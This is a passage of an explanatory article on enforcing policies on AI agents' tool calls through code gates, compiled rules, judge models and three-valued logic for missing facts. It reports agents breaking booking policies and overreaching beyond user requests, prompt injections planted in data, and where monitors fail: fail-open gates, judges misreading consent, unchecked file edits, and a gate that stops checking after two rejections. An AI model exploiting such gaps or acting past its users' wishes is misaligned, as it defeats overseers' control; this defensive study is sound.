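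The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in the gates blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, a gate that checked whether calls were well-formed rejected no calls in 200 entries.

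If one of these gates crashes, the program records the error and lets the call run. Reddy and colleagues made the gates fail open so that faulty ones would not add false blocks. This makes sense for an experiment that measures completed tasks. At a real airline, a crash in the cancellation gate would let through the cancellations it is meant to block.

### Turning a written policy into code

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand. A company's policy can run to hundreds of lines, so others have a language model translate it into rules before the agent starts work. Ordinary code then evaluates those rules.

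Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built one such compiler, which works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for the clauses, five times over. It can only choose conditions from a fixed list that engineers have already written as code.
3. A program checks each proposed rule against the definitions of the tools, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts agree on.
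4. It writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For the airline policy, 79 proposals became 10 rules. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of hand-written rules to measure the share of the agent's booking changes that broke the policy, which fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The checker blocked 226 attempts, so the agent made only a third as many changes, but it completed more tasks.

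Palumbo and colleagues also translated the τ²-bench policies, into Datalog. Together with the hand-written gates, this gives three sets of results on the same 50 airline tasks:

| Source | Agent's model | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
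| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |

Six of the seven comparisons favour the gate, though the gain for Gemma could be due to chance. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely on the same small set of tasks, whose tools were built to accept forbidden calls. In the retail half of the benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues found an average gain of about 1 point, while Yu and colleagues found a loss of about 2 points, which could also be due to chance.

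The rules interfere more with legitimate tasks that resemble attacks. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile commands in the data an agent reads. They started with a basic defence, a prompt that repeated the user's request, and then added rules about where each argument came from. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the checker blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have planted a false one.

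Code compiled from a written policy can omit much of it. The NOMOS compiler found rules in only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. On the retail tasks, the checker missed 40 violations, 21 of which involved two clauses that had no compiled rule.

A compiled rule can also block actions that the written policy allows. Under the airline's policy, customers can't modify basic-economy flights but can change cabin. Both changes go through the same tool, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for every basic-economy booking, so it also refused cabin upgrades.

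A rule written in prose can also leave open a question that code has to settle. The airline requires the user's confirmation before a change. If the agent lists three changes and the user says yes once, that might count for all three or only for the first. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy if each change needed a new confirmation, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation covered the whole batch. The policy also tells the agent to list the details before it asks, but they left this out of the rules they used to measure violations because code can't easily check it.

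The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. NOMOS has prohibitions, which block a tool while a condition is true, and preconditions, which block it until a condition is true. "Block if the account is on hold" lets the action run when the status is missing, whereas "block until the account is confirmed clear" stops it. Yu and colleagues therefore have the compiler prefer preconditions for confirmations and authorisations. Wording matters in Datalog too, because it treats any fact it can't derive as false. A FORGE rule that requires an approval blocks when the approval record is missing, but the rule against leaking secrets lets an email through when the file has lost its "sensitive" label.

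### Catching bad rules before deployment

Some translation errors are visible from the rule and the list of tools alone. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that step. Another proposed rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight's status.

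Yu and colleagues' compiler catches these errors by comparing lists of names. For each condition, engineers record which tools can make it true and which arguments it reads. The compiler then removes a tool from a rule if the agent needs that tool to satisfy the rule, or if the tool lacks the argument that the condition reads. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones for such faults. With all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger model still produced a rule that required authentication in the airline system, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

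Other errors appear only when the rule is tested on an agent's real actions. In a test on a telephone company's policy, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send them. The rule passed every check on its form, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old transcripts from an agent that had no checker. In runs where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

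Zhao and colleagues use replay as a condition for accepting rules. In their system, a language model writes rules from an agent's past runs. The system accepts a set of rules only if they would have blocked something in at least 30% of failed runs and no more than 10% of the actions in successful ones. In an early trial, the model saw only failed runs, and its rules wrongly blocked 61% of successful runs.

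Formal analysis of a policy doesn't need transcripts. Palumbo and colleagues note that analysts can search a Datalog policy for rules that contradict each other, rules made redundant by a broader one, and the conditions under which the policy would block a given action. Cedar has a similar analyser. These searches may miss some problems in policies with recursive rules, such as those that trace influence through FORGE's graph. Yu and colleagues' compiler uses a simpler check that examines rules one at a time, so it accepts a pair in which each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

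None of these methods can show that a rule means what the policy's author intended. Palumbo and colleagues also check that some rule covers each requirement and that some requirement justifies each rule. A person or a model still has to compare the rules with the requirements, and both can make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues found that their compiled airline rules and the hand-written rules agreed on all 228 refusals. These included the mistaken refusals of cabin upgrades, because the person who wrote the rules by hand had also blocked the whole tool.

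## Rules that a language model has to judge

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent may refund only customers who have asked for their money back. A customer writes, "My coffee machine arrived cracked, what can you do for me?", and the agent proposes a refund of $180. Code that compares numbers or names cannot determine whether the customer has asked for a refund, whether an email summarises a document faithfully, or whether a user wanted a particular file deleted. For such rules, a checker can call a judge model, a language model that reads the rule and the proposed action and decides whether the action satisfies the rule.

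### What a judge receives and returns

Google Cloud has a service called semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, that uses a language model to judge an agent's tool calls. Google's gateway intercepts the reply from the agent's model before the agent receives it. The gateway passes the proposed tool call to the policy engine, along with the company's rules and the chat history. A language model in the engine then returns ALLOW or DENY with a written reason. If it returns DENY, the engine replaces the tool call with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, checking one refund takes 1,816 input tokens and 43 output tokens.

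Developers differ on how much information to give a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the judge for the company's coding agent. This judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text because it may contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and it removes tool outputs because attackers can plant commands there. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the judge cannot determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. Anthropic also tried a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

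### Google's judge reviews every tool call

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent can search the shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses, no matter how urgent the request is or how senior the person making it is.

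| Proposed action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The call passes both checks |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Deny | The company's rule forbids it |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, after reading a document with a hidden order to do so | Deny | The user did not ask for it |

The last denial comes from a separate user-intent check, which compares each call with what the user asked for. It is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. An administrator can switch it off so that the judge applies only the company's rules.

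Code could compare the email addresses in this example, but it would struggle to recognise unreleased results paraphrased in the body of an email. Other examples from Google don't need a judge. One forbids automatic refunds above $75, which code can enforce exactly. Writing that limit in plain English lets a compliance team change it without touching the code, but a language model then has to compare each refund with the limit and may get it wrong.

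Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends using it alongside other controls. She also advises starting in dry-run mode, which blocks nothing, like AWS's "log only" mode. A team can then see which legitimate calls the judge would have stopped. A dry run is less useful for finding violations the judge would miss, because the agent may not attempt any serious ones during that period.

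Google Cloud tells administrators to state exact limits in their rules and to avoid soft phrases such as "try to avoid". Administrators also have to supply the facts a rule depends on, because the judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. For a rule about what may happen "before the earnings release", Sehrawat advises putting the earnings date in the agent's instructions. Otherwise, the judge has to apply the rule without the date.

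### Sapien's judge answers one narrow question

*Sapien*, a paper from October 2026, leaves much less for the judge to decide. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before it has read anything an attacker could have planted. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of notes.md, the policy lets the agent read that file and then send one email to Alice's address. Code checks the order of the calls, the file and the recipient. The judge receives only the file's contents and the draft email, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the email is a faithful summary.

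A sentence planted in notes.md could make the judge wrongly answer yes. Alice might then get a misleading summary, but the attacker still could not send the email to anyone else, because the judge can only add a restriction to those in the code. Nothing in the code overrides a mistaken no, however. In one test, a user asked to update a "standing order" for rent. The bank's records stored it as a one-time payment, and the judge rejected the update.

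The researchers tested security by assuming the worst. They supposed that an attacker controlled the agent completely and that every question to the judge came back yes, then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy would allow and that achieved the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools for each task, on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications:

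| Benchmark | Attacks tested | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

These figures measure only the code's checks, not the judge's. On each benchmark, more than four in five of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, usually because the harm was in what the agent wrote. A judge might catch some of those, but *Sapien* does not measure how many.

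The restrictions only slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien finished between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, the success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. The judge accounted for most of the time spent on checks during a task. It added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, although most tasks used it at most once. The checks in code took under a millisecond per step.

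### A judge that acts only when it is nearly certain

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) presents JevAct, which divides the work between code and a judge differently. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into code that checks the records and yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked to cancel this booking. For each question, the judge, a model called Kev-27B, returns the probability that the answer is yes instead of writing text.

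JevAct treats an answer as no only if the probability of yes is 0.05 or lower. If an answer or the code indicates a violation, JevAct discards the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can then revise the call or submit it again. After two rejections, the agent's next proposal runs without a check, so JevAct cannot enforce a rule against an agent that persists.

The researchers switched parts of the gate on and off while GPT-4.1 worked through the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench:

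| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every booking change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

Code checks produced most of the gain. Adding the judge increased the number of completed tasks by about two, which could be chance in a single run. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, rejecting calls at random and using the full gate each raised the share of tasks completed in all three attempts from 32% to 42%. That agent seems to have benefited from reconsidering its calls rather than from the judge's verdicts.

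All eight agents improved on the benchmark's telephone-support tasks, where the gate mainly stops agents from giving up too early. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.7% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 39.5%. But the gain disappeared in a test where the researchers replaced the model that plays the customer. They left this check off for the airline tasks because it had flagged 26% of the handovers to a person in conversations that ended correctly.

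### How often judges are wrong

To measure how accurate the judge is, researchers need a set of actions already labelled as safe or unsafe, so that they can count false blocks and misses (violations that the judge lets through). They cannot infer its accuracy from a rise in completed tasks.

Anthropic has published the most figures on a judge of this kind, the one in Claude Code. In auto mode, this judge replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. It does not check read-only tools or edits to files inside the project, and Anthropic's fixed "deny" and "ask" rules apply before the judge runs. All other actions go through up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the same model reasons step by step and decides again.

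Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds later tests, including one with attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. An outside test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* used deliberately ambiguous requests to manage servers and software. Here are the results next to those for Kev-27B:

| Judge | Test set | False blocks | Misses | Source |
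|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff | 0.4% | | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,053 trials with a clearly dangerous command | | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the judge | | 7% | Anthropic |
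| Claude Code | 128 ambiguous scenarios | | 81% | Machine Heart |
| Kev-27B | 260 airline calls, of which 101 were wrong | 1.3% | 68% | *Think Before You Act* |

The miss rates range from 5.7% to 81% largely because the tests differ so much in difficulty. An obviously dangerous command is easier to judge than a vague request from a user. The 17% rate was measured on the most realistic dangerous actions, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

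In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every version did more harm than good.

The 81% partly reflects gaps in what the judge checks, so a more accurate judge would still have missed many of the risky changes. According to Machine Heart, these were made through file edits, which never reach the judge.

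Anthropic also reports that 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode all failed. This is weak evidence of how well the judge works, because attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, even with permission checks switched off.

A false-block rate of 0.4% applies to each tool call, so an agent that made 100 harmless calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. Anthropic's staff probably use the agent for different work than other customers do, so the rate elsewhere may differ.

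Because Kev-27B acted only when it was nearly certain, it missed many of the wrong calls. It caught only 32 of the 101 wrong calls and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. The questions were part of the problem, because 42 of the wrong calls followed the airline's policy but did not match what the user wanted. Even a perfect judge using these questions would have let those calls through. Among smaller versions of the judge, Kev-9B caught ten of the wrong calls and Kev-0.8B caught none.

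### Why a judge rarely returns "no answer"

The lookup for R2 fails visibly when the fraud service does not reply, but a language model judge that is missing a fact usually produces a verdict anyway. Google's engine and the first stage of Anthropic's judge each have two possible answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so one answer will get a higher probability than the other even if the conversation contains nothing relevant. The program that reads the reply cannot distinguish a 51% yes from a 99% yes unless it also receives the probabilities.

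The wording of a question can lead a model to overlook missing information. For the telephone-support tasks, JevAct's checklist had to establish whether the agent had dealt with roaming before it gave up. An early version counted the step as settled if the agent had enabled roaming "or the user is not traveling", so the step could look settled when nobody had asked the customer about travel. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that writes the checklist that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out.

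A developer can create a "no answer" result by setting two thresholds on the judge's probability. Let p be the probability of "yes, this action satisfies the rule". The checker could accept a yes when p is at least 0.95, accept a no when p is at most 0.05, and treat anything between as no answer. These limits are only an illustration. The table compares them with a judge that must pick the likelier answer and with JevAct's single cut-off:

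| p | Likelier answer | JevAct | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No answer |
| 0.30 | No | Yes | No answer |
| 0.02 | No | No | No |

At 0.30, the judge rates a violation as more likely than not, but JevAct counts the answer as a yes, so it effectively fails open when the judgment is uncertain.

Thresholds work only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. *Think Before You Act* warns that Kev's probabilities may not be calibrated, and a limit that suits one model may not suit another. The researchers chose a limit of 0.05 for the larger model. On the shorter airline inputs, the smaller Kev-9B caught 8 of 69 wrong calls at that limit and 16 at 0.10, with no false alarms at either.

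When a judge returns only a verdict, the checker can run the same check several times and treat differing verdicts as no answer. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, shows how verdicts can vary. AWS's guardrail scores a text between 0 and 1, and the rule in this test blocked anything above 0.2 for violence. Jinno sent the same threat in Japanese four times. The gateway blocked it three times and let it through once, probably because the score varied around the limit.

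If the true chance of a block is three in four, a checker that asks once lets the threat through a quarter of the time. A checker that asks four times and acts only on a unanimous result would get no answer in about 68% of cases, since the chance that all four agree is 0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴, or 0.32. It would also make four calls instead of one. Repeating the question reveals only unstable verdicts. If a judge reads "clean up the PR" as consent every time, it will give the same wrong answer four times.

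Anthropic's two stages already give two judgments on a call, and the second stage's decision stands when they disagree. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls and the full pipeline blocks 0.4%, so the stages disagree on about 8% of them. The second stage also raises the miss rate on real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. If Anthropic treated disagreement as no answer and blocked the call, it would catch the overreaching actions that only the first stage flags, but about one harmless call in twelve would wait for someone to decide.

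### When the judge does not reply

A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. The coding agent Qwen Code blocks the action if the judge is unreachable, times out or returns an unreadable response, according to *Auto Mode*, part of its documentation. It then shows an error message that the judge was unavailable, so users can distinguish this from a block for an unsafe action.

Google's documentation is less clear. Its sample configuration for connecting the gateway to the policy engine sets "failOpen: false", which suggests that the gateway blocks if it cannot reach the engine. The guide does not explain the setting or cover what happens when the engine is running but its judge times out. According to the guide, the engine cannot handle replies that the agent's model streams piece by piece, and these result in either an error or no verdict.

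Neither of Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode describes what happens when the judge times out. Anthropic's guide to permission modes covers a different situation, in which auto mode is not available to a session and the session starts in manual mode, where a person approves actions. Neither *Sapien* nor *Think Before You Act* specifies what happens when a call to the judge fails, although *Think Before You Act* does count a crash in the code that checks the records as no violation.

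Jinno discovered by accident that AWS's gateway blocks requests when it cannot evaluate a guardrail rule. A single rule covering two model services worked for one of them, but the gateway refused every request to the other, including harmless ones. According to the error message, the policy could not be evaluated because an attribute was missing. Writing a separate rule for each service fixed the problem.

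## Why a rule can have no answer, and when that matters

Jinno's guardrail rule and the shop's R2 were each missing a fact, but the fixes are different. Jinno had to rewrite the rule because every request to the second model service would have lacked the same attribute. The shop may only need to ask the fraud service again. Some rules can't be answered whatever anyone does, and sometimes the missing answer doesn't affect the decision.

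### Causes and repairs

| Cause | Example | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The fraud service returns no status for the account | Retrying, if the source has the fact |
| Stale fact | The account's status is a day old | Retrying, to fetch a fresh copy |
| Wrong type | The agent writes the amount as the text "180 dollars" | A corrected call, or a rule that converts the value |
| Malformed rule | R3 misspells the name of the order date | Rewriting |
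| Timeout | The order database replies too slowly | Retrying, unless the lookup is always too slow |
| Unreachable policy engine | The network between gateway and engine fails | Retrying once the network is back |
| Unrecognised tool | The shop adds a voucher tool that its rules do not cover | Rewriting, to cover the tool |
| Vague term | "Refunds must be reasonable" | Rewriting |
| Unknowable consequence | "Send nothing that will lose us a customer" | Nothing, before the action runs |
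| Conflicting rules | One rule permits the refund and another forbids it | Rewriting, to set a priority |

Retrying never helps if the application omits a fact by design. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in Cedar rules, describes a rule that forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a field called "viaAdminNetwork" is true. For ordinary connections, the application leaves this field out instead of setting it to false, so the rule has no answer for the connections it is meant to stop. The developer can make the application always fill in the field or make the rule first check whether the field is present.

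Stale facts are harder to notice because the rule still comes out true or false. Morisset, Ravidas and Zannone (2020) warn in *On Attribute Retrieval in ABAC* that facts fetched from outside sources can be incorrect and lead to incorrect decisions. A checker can detect a stale fact only if the fact carries a date and the rules set a maximum age. Wu and colleagues' EBL-Core, for example, rejects expired evidence.

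A value of the wrong type can also go unnoticed. According to Cedar's documentation, checking whether text is greater than a number causes an error, but checking whether the two are equal returns false. Suppose the fraud service sends a risk score as the text "3". A rule against refunds to accounts that score above 2 then has no answer, but a rule against refunds to accounts that score exactly 3 evaluates to false, so the refund goes ahead without any error.

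Developers can catch most misspelt names and type errors before deployment by checking the rules against a schema, which lists the facts in each request and their types. Cedar's developers have proved that rules that pass this check in its default mode can fail in only two ways if the requests match the schema. A sum can be too large for 64 bits, or a rule can refer to a user or object that is missing from the data. A later change to the schema can break rules that passed.

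A timeout or lost connection usually leaves only some rules without an answer, for example when the fraud service is down. If the engine itself is down, no rule has an answer. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) gives both kinds of outage as reasons evaluation may fail.

Some rules have an answer even when the checker does not recognise the tool. If every permission names the tools it covers, none of them covers a new voucher tool, so default deny blocks it. But a rule against "any tool that moves money" has no answer until someone records whether vouchers count as money. *Failure Behavior*, part of the documentation for the small open-source checker CapFence, lists an "unknown capability", a missing policy and a malformed policy as failures to reach a decision.

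When a rule uses a vague term, the checker can have every fact and still lack an answer. Two managers who have read the same order may disagree about whether a $180 refund is reasonable. A judge model will usually give a verdict anyway, but the verdict only reflects one reading of the word. The shop could replace "reasonable" with "up to $200", which code can test, but the rule would then refuse a fair refund of $210.

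Nobody can know before an email goes out whether it will lose a customer, because that depends on how the customer reacts. Some consequences are uncertain even when the action happens entirely inside a computer. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no program can determine, for every possible script, whether running it will delete a file. The usual solution is to instead enforce a rule that limits the damage without predicting it, such as requiring a backup before the agent runs any script.

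Conflicting rules are different because each rule has an answer, but together they leave the decision open. Suppose the shop permits refunds to Platinum customers at any time but forbids all refunds after 90 days. Both rules apply to a Platinum customer on day 100. Cedar applies the prohibition, and Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* specifies several strategies for resolving conflicts between policies. But a priority between permissions and prohibitions can't settle every conflict. If one rule requires a reply within the hour and another forbids replies without a manager's approval, the agent will break one of them whenever the manager is away.

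### Kleene's tables

If a condition counted as false whenever its fact was missing, the $180 refund would go through. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) notes that access control systems usually don't treat such conditions as false by default. FACPL, the policy language it analyses, has separate values for a missing fact and for an error such as a type mismatch. The distinction helps an operator, who may need to fix the two in different ways.

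For working out a decision, one extra value is enough. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced it in 1938 for computations that may never return a result, one of the problems that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* lists as motives for going beyond true and false. In a checker, "unknown" means that the condition is either true or false but the checker cannot tell which. Kleene's rules for "and" and "or" are as follows, and the order of A and B does not matter:

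| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False |

The table for "not" is shorter:

| A | Not A |
|---|---|
| True | False |
| Unknown | Unknown |
| False | True |

When a rule joins two conditions, an unknown one matters only when the other does not determine the result. "False and unknown" is false because an "and" needs both parts to be true, and "true or unknown" is true because an "or" needs only one.

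The shop allows a refund if R1 is true and neither prohibition is, which in symbols is R1 and (not R2) and (not R3). While the fraud service is silent, three refunds come out like this:

| Refund | R1: up to $500 | R2: on fraud hold | R3: over 90 days | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180, after 30 days | True | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| $700, after 30 days | False | Unknown | False | No |
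| $180, after 120 days | True | Unknown | True | No |

The $700 refund fails R1 whatever the fraud service would have replied, and no other permission covers it. The refund after 120 days fails because of R3. Only the first refund depends on the missing fact. The checker could test R1 and R3 first and contact the fraud service only when both are satisfied. Outages of the service would then affect fewer refunds.

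However, testing conditions in a fixed order can hide a broken one. One Cloud Please gives an example of a rule that permits a login if it comes from the primary site or if the user has a "break-glass" account, which is kept for emergencies. The second condition contains a typo, but Cedar skips it whenever the first is true. The typo can therefore go unnoticed until the primary site fails and someone needs the emergency account.

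The order in which conditions are checked can also create unknowns that Kleene's tables would avoid. Cedar's documentation has a rule that permits access if the user's name is "superuser" or their job level is above 8. If the record has no name, the rule stops with an error at the first condition, even for an employee at level 9. In Kleene's table the result would be true, because "unknown or true" is true.

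Some designers choose stricter tables. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011), a language for access rules, uses a version of "and" that is unknown whenever either part is unknown, even if the other part is false. It uses this "and" when deciding whether a rule covers a request, so that a request missing a required fact always shows up as incomplete. If the shop combined its three rules this way, the $700 refund would have no answer either.

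### Testing every possible value

The general test for whether a missing fact matters has three steps:

1. List the missing facts and the values that each could have.
2. Evaluate the rules under every combination of those values.
3. If every combination gives the same decision, that is the decision. If the results differ, there is no answer.

The shop forbids the $180 refund if the account is on hold and allows it otherwise, so the decision is unanswered. The shop refuses the $700 refund whether or not the account is on hold.

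This test sometimes finds an answer where Kleene's tables return "unknown". Suppose the shop permits refunds of up to $500 to customers in the European Union and up to $300 to customers elsewhere. The agent proposes a refund of $180, and the customer's country is missing. Let x stand for "the customer is in the EU". The amount is within both limits, so the rule permits the refund if "x or not x" is true, which it is for every customer. In Kleene's tables, though, x is unknown, so "not x" is unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown. The tables cannot record that both unknowns come from the same fact and that one must be true if the other is false.

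Databases have the same weakness. *No More Nulls!* (2023) explains that SQL, the standard query language, returns UNKNOWN for any comparison with a missing value and combines the results by Kleene's rules. A search for orders worth "at most $500 or more than $500" therefore leaves out every order with no recorded amount. Database researchers call a result that holds for every possible value of the missing data a "certain answer". *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites work showing that SQL can miss certain answers and can return answers that are not certain. A checker that relies on SQL queries may therefore receive a definite result that the data does not support.

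For ordinary rules built from "and", "or" and "not", Kleene's tables may return "unknown" when the decision is certain, but when they return true or false, the full test gives the same result. So a checker can use the tables first and run the full test only if the result is unknown.

The drawback of the full test is that the number of cases grows exponentially. With n missing yes-or-no facts, the checker has 2ⁿ cases to evaluate:

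| Missing facts | Cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

A refund with one or two missing facts is easy to check, but an outage of the customer database could remove dozens of facts at once. For many sets of rules, other methods avoid listing every case. No known method is fast for all sets of rules, because finding certain answers in databases, meaning answers that hold however the missing facts are filled in, is formally classed as coNP-hard.

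A fact with many possible values can need only a few cases. If the amount is missing, R1 needs two, one for amounts up to $500 and one for larger amounts. The developer also has to exclude combinations that cannot occur. If the fraud service only puts holds on open accounts, testing a closed account on hold could produce a disagreement that no real account would produce.

The same test works for some of the other causes. If R3 contains a typo, the checker can evaluate the policy with R3 true and again with R3 false, and it will refuse the $700 refund both times. If managers agree that a "reasonable" refund stops somewhere between $100 and $300, a $40 refund is reasonable and a $700 refund is not, wherever in that range the limit falls, but the $180 refund remains undecided. The test doesn't help when rules conflict, because no fact is missing, or when the engine is unreachable, because nothing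 can run the test.

*On missing attributes in access control* (2015) extends the test by giving each possible value a probability, so the shop can tell how likely each result is. If one account in 500 were on hold, there would be a 99.8% chance that the rules allow the $180 refund. The shop would still have to decide whether that is high enough. The paper also shows that two existing systems, PTaCL and the XACML standard, can return a set of possible decisions that does not match those that could really occur.

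### Gaps that do not show

The test requires the checker to know that something is missing. Crampton and Morisset give an example of how this can fail. Company A opens its confidential files to its staff unless they also work for B, a competitor. If someone who works for both sends a request that lists only A as an employer, the request looks complete, and the company's policy allows it. Crampton and Morisset call this an attribute-hiding attack.

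An agent can produce the same gap without an attack. AWS's bulk-discount rule excludes seasonal products, and the model supplies the list of product types. If an order contains ordinary and seasonal products but the model lists only the ordinary ones, the engine detects no missing fact and permits the discount. To prevent this, the checker would have to fetch the whole list directly from the order.

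Crampton and Morisset's defence is to return every decision that the missing facts leave possible, and to allow the request only if "allow" is the sole possibility. They prove that this works if removing facts from a request either leaves the result of each condition in the rules unchanged or makes it unknown. Removing facts can then add possible decisions but never take one away. A request that the full facts would deny still has "deny" among its possibilities, so hiding a fact cannot get it through.

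Facts with several values can break this condition, because deleting B from the list of employers changes "works for B" from true to false rather than to unknown. Crampton and Morisset therefore assume for this proof that the source of a fact returns either all its values or none. A personnel database might satisfy that assumption, but a list that the model writes does not.

### Rules that remain open while the agent works

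The missing fact may also lie in the future, because a rule about a whole sequence of actions can stay undecided until the agent acts again. This problem is familiar from runtime verification, the study of programs that monitor other programs as they run. As *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* recounts, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart addressed it with a logic called LTL₃. Its rules use terms such as "always" and "eventually", and it gives one of three verdicts on the actions so far:

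- True, if every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- False, if every possible continuation violates it.
- Inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

This is the test over every possible value again, with the agent's future actions as the missing facts. The monitor may give a final verdict only if no later event could change it, as *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) puts the requirement. For an agent that may run indefinitely, three rules behave quite differently:

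| Rule | What makes it true | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| No external email after reading a confidential file | Nothing | Such an email |
| The customer eventually gets a reply | A reply | Nothing |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | Nothing | Nothing |

No finite observation can show whether the agent follows or breaks the payment rule, because any unconfirmed payment could still be confirmed and a new payment could always go unconfirmed. Runtime verification researchers call such rules non-monitorable, although they define the term in several ways. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) sets out these definitions formally.

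A checker should block an action that would make the verdict false, rather than block whenever the verdict is "?". The email rule remains inconclusive as long as the agent follows it, so blocking on "?" would stop the agent's first action. That test is enough to enforce the email rule, but it would never block anything under the payment rule, which no action can make false.

Bauer and colleagues later replaced "?" with two provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false". The payment rule is presumably false after a payment and becomes presumably true when the confirmation arrives. A shop could use these verdicts to send an employee a list of unconfirmed payments at the end of each day.

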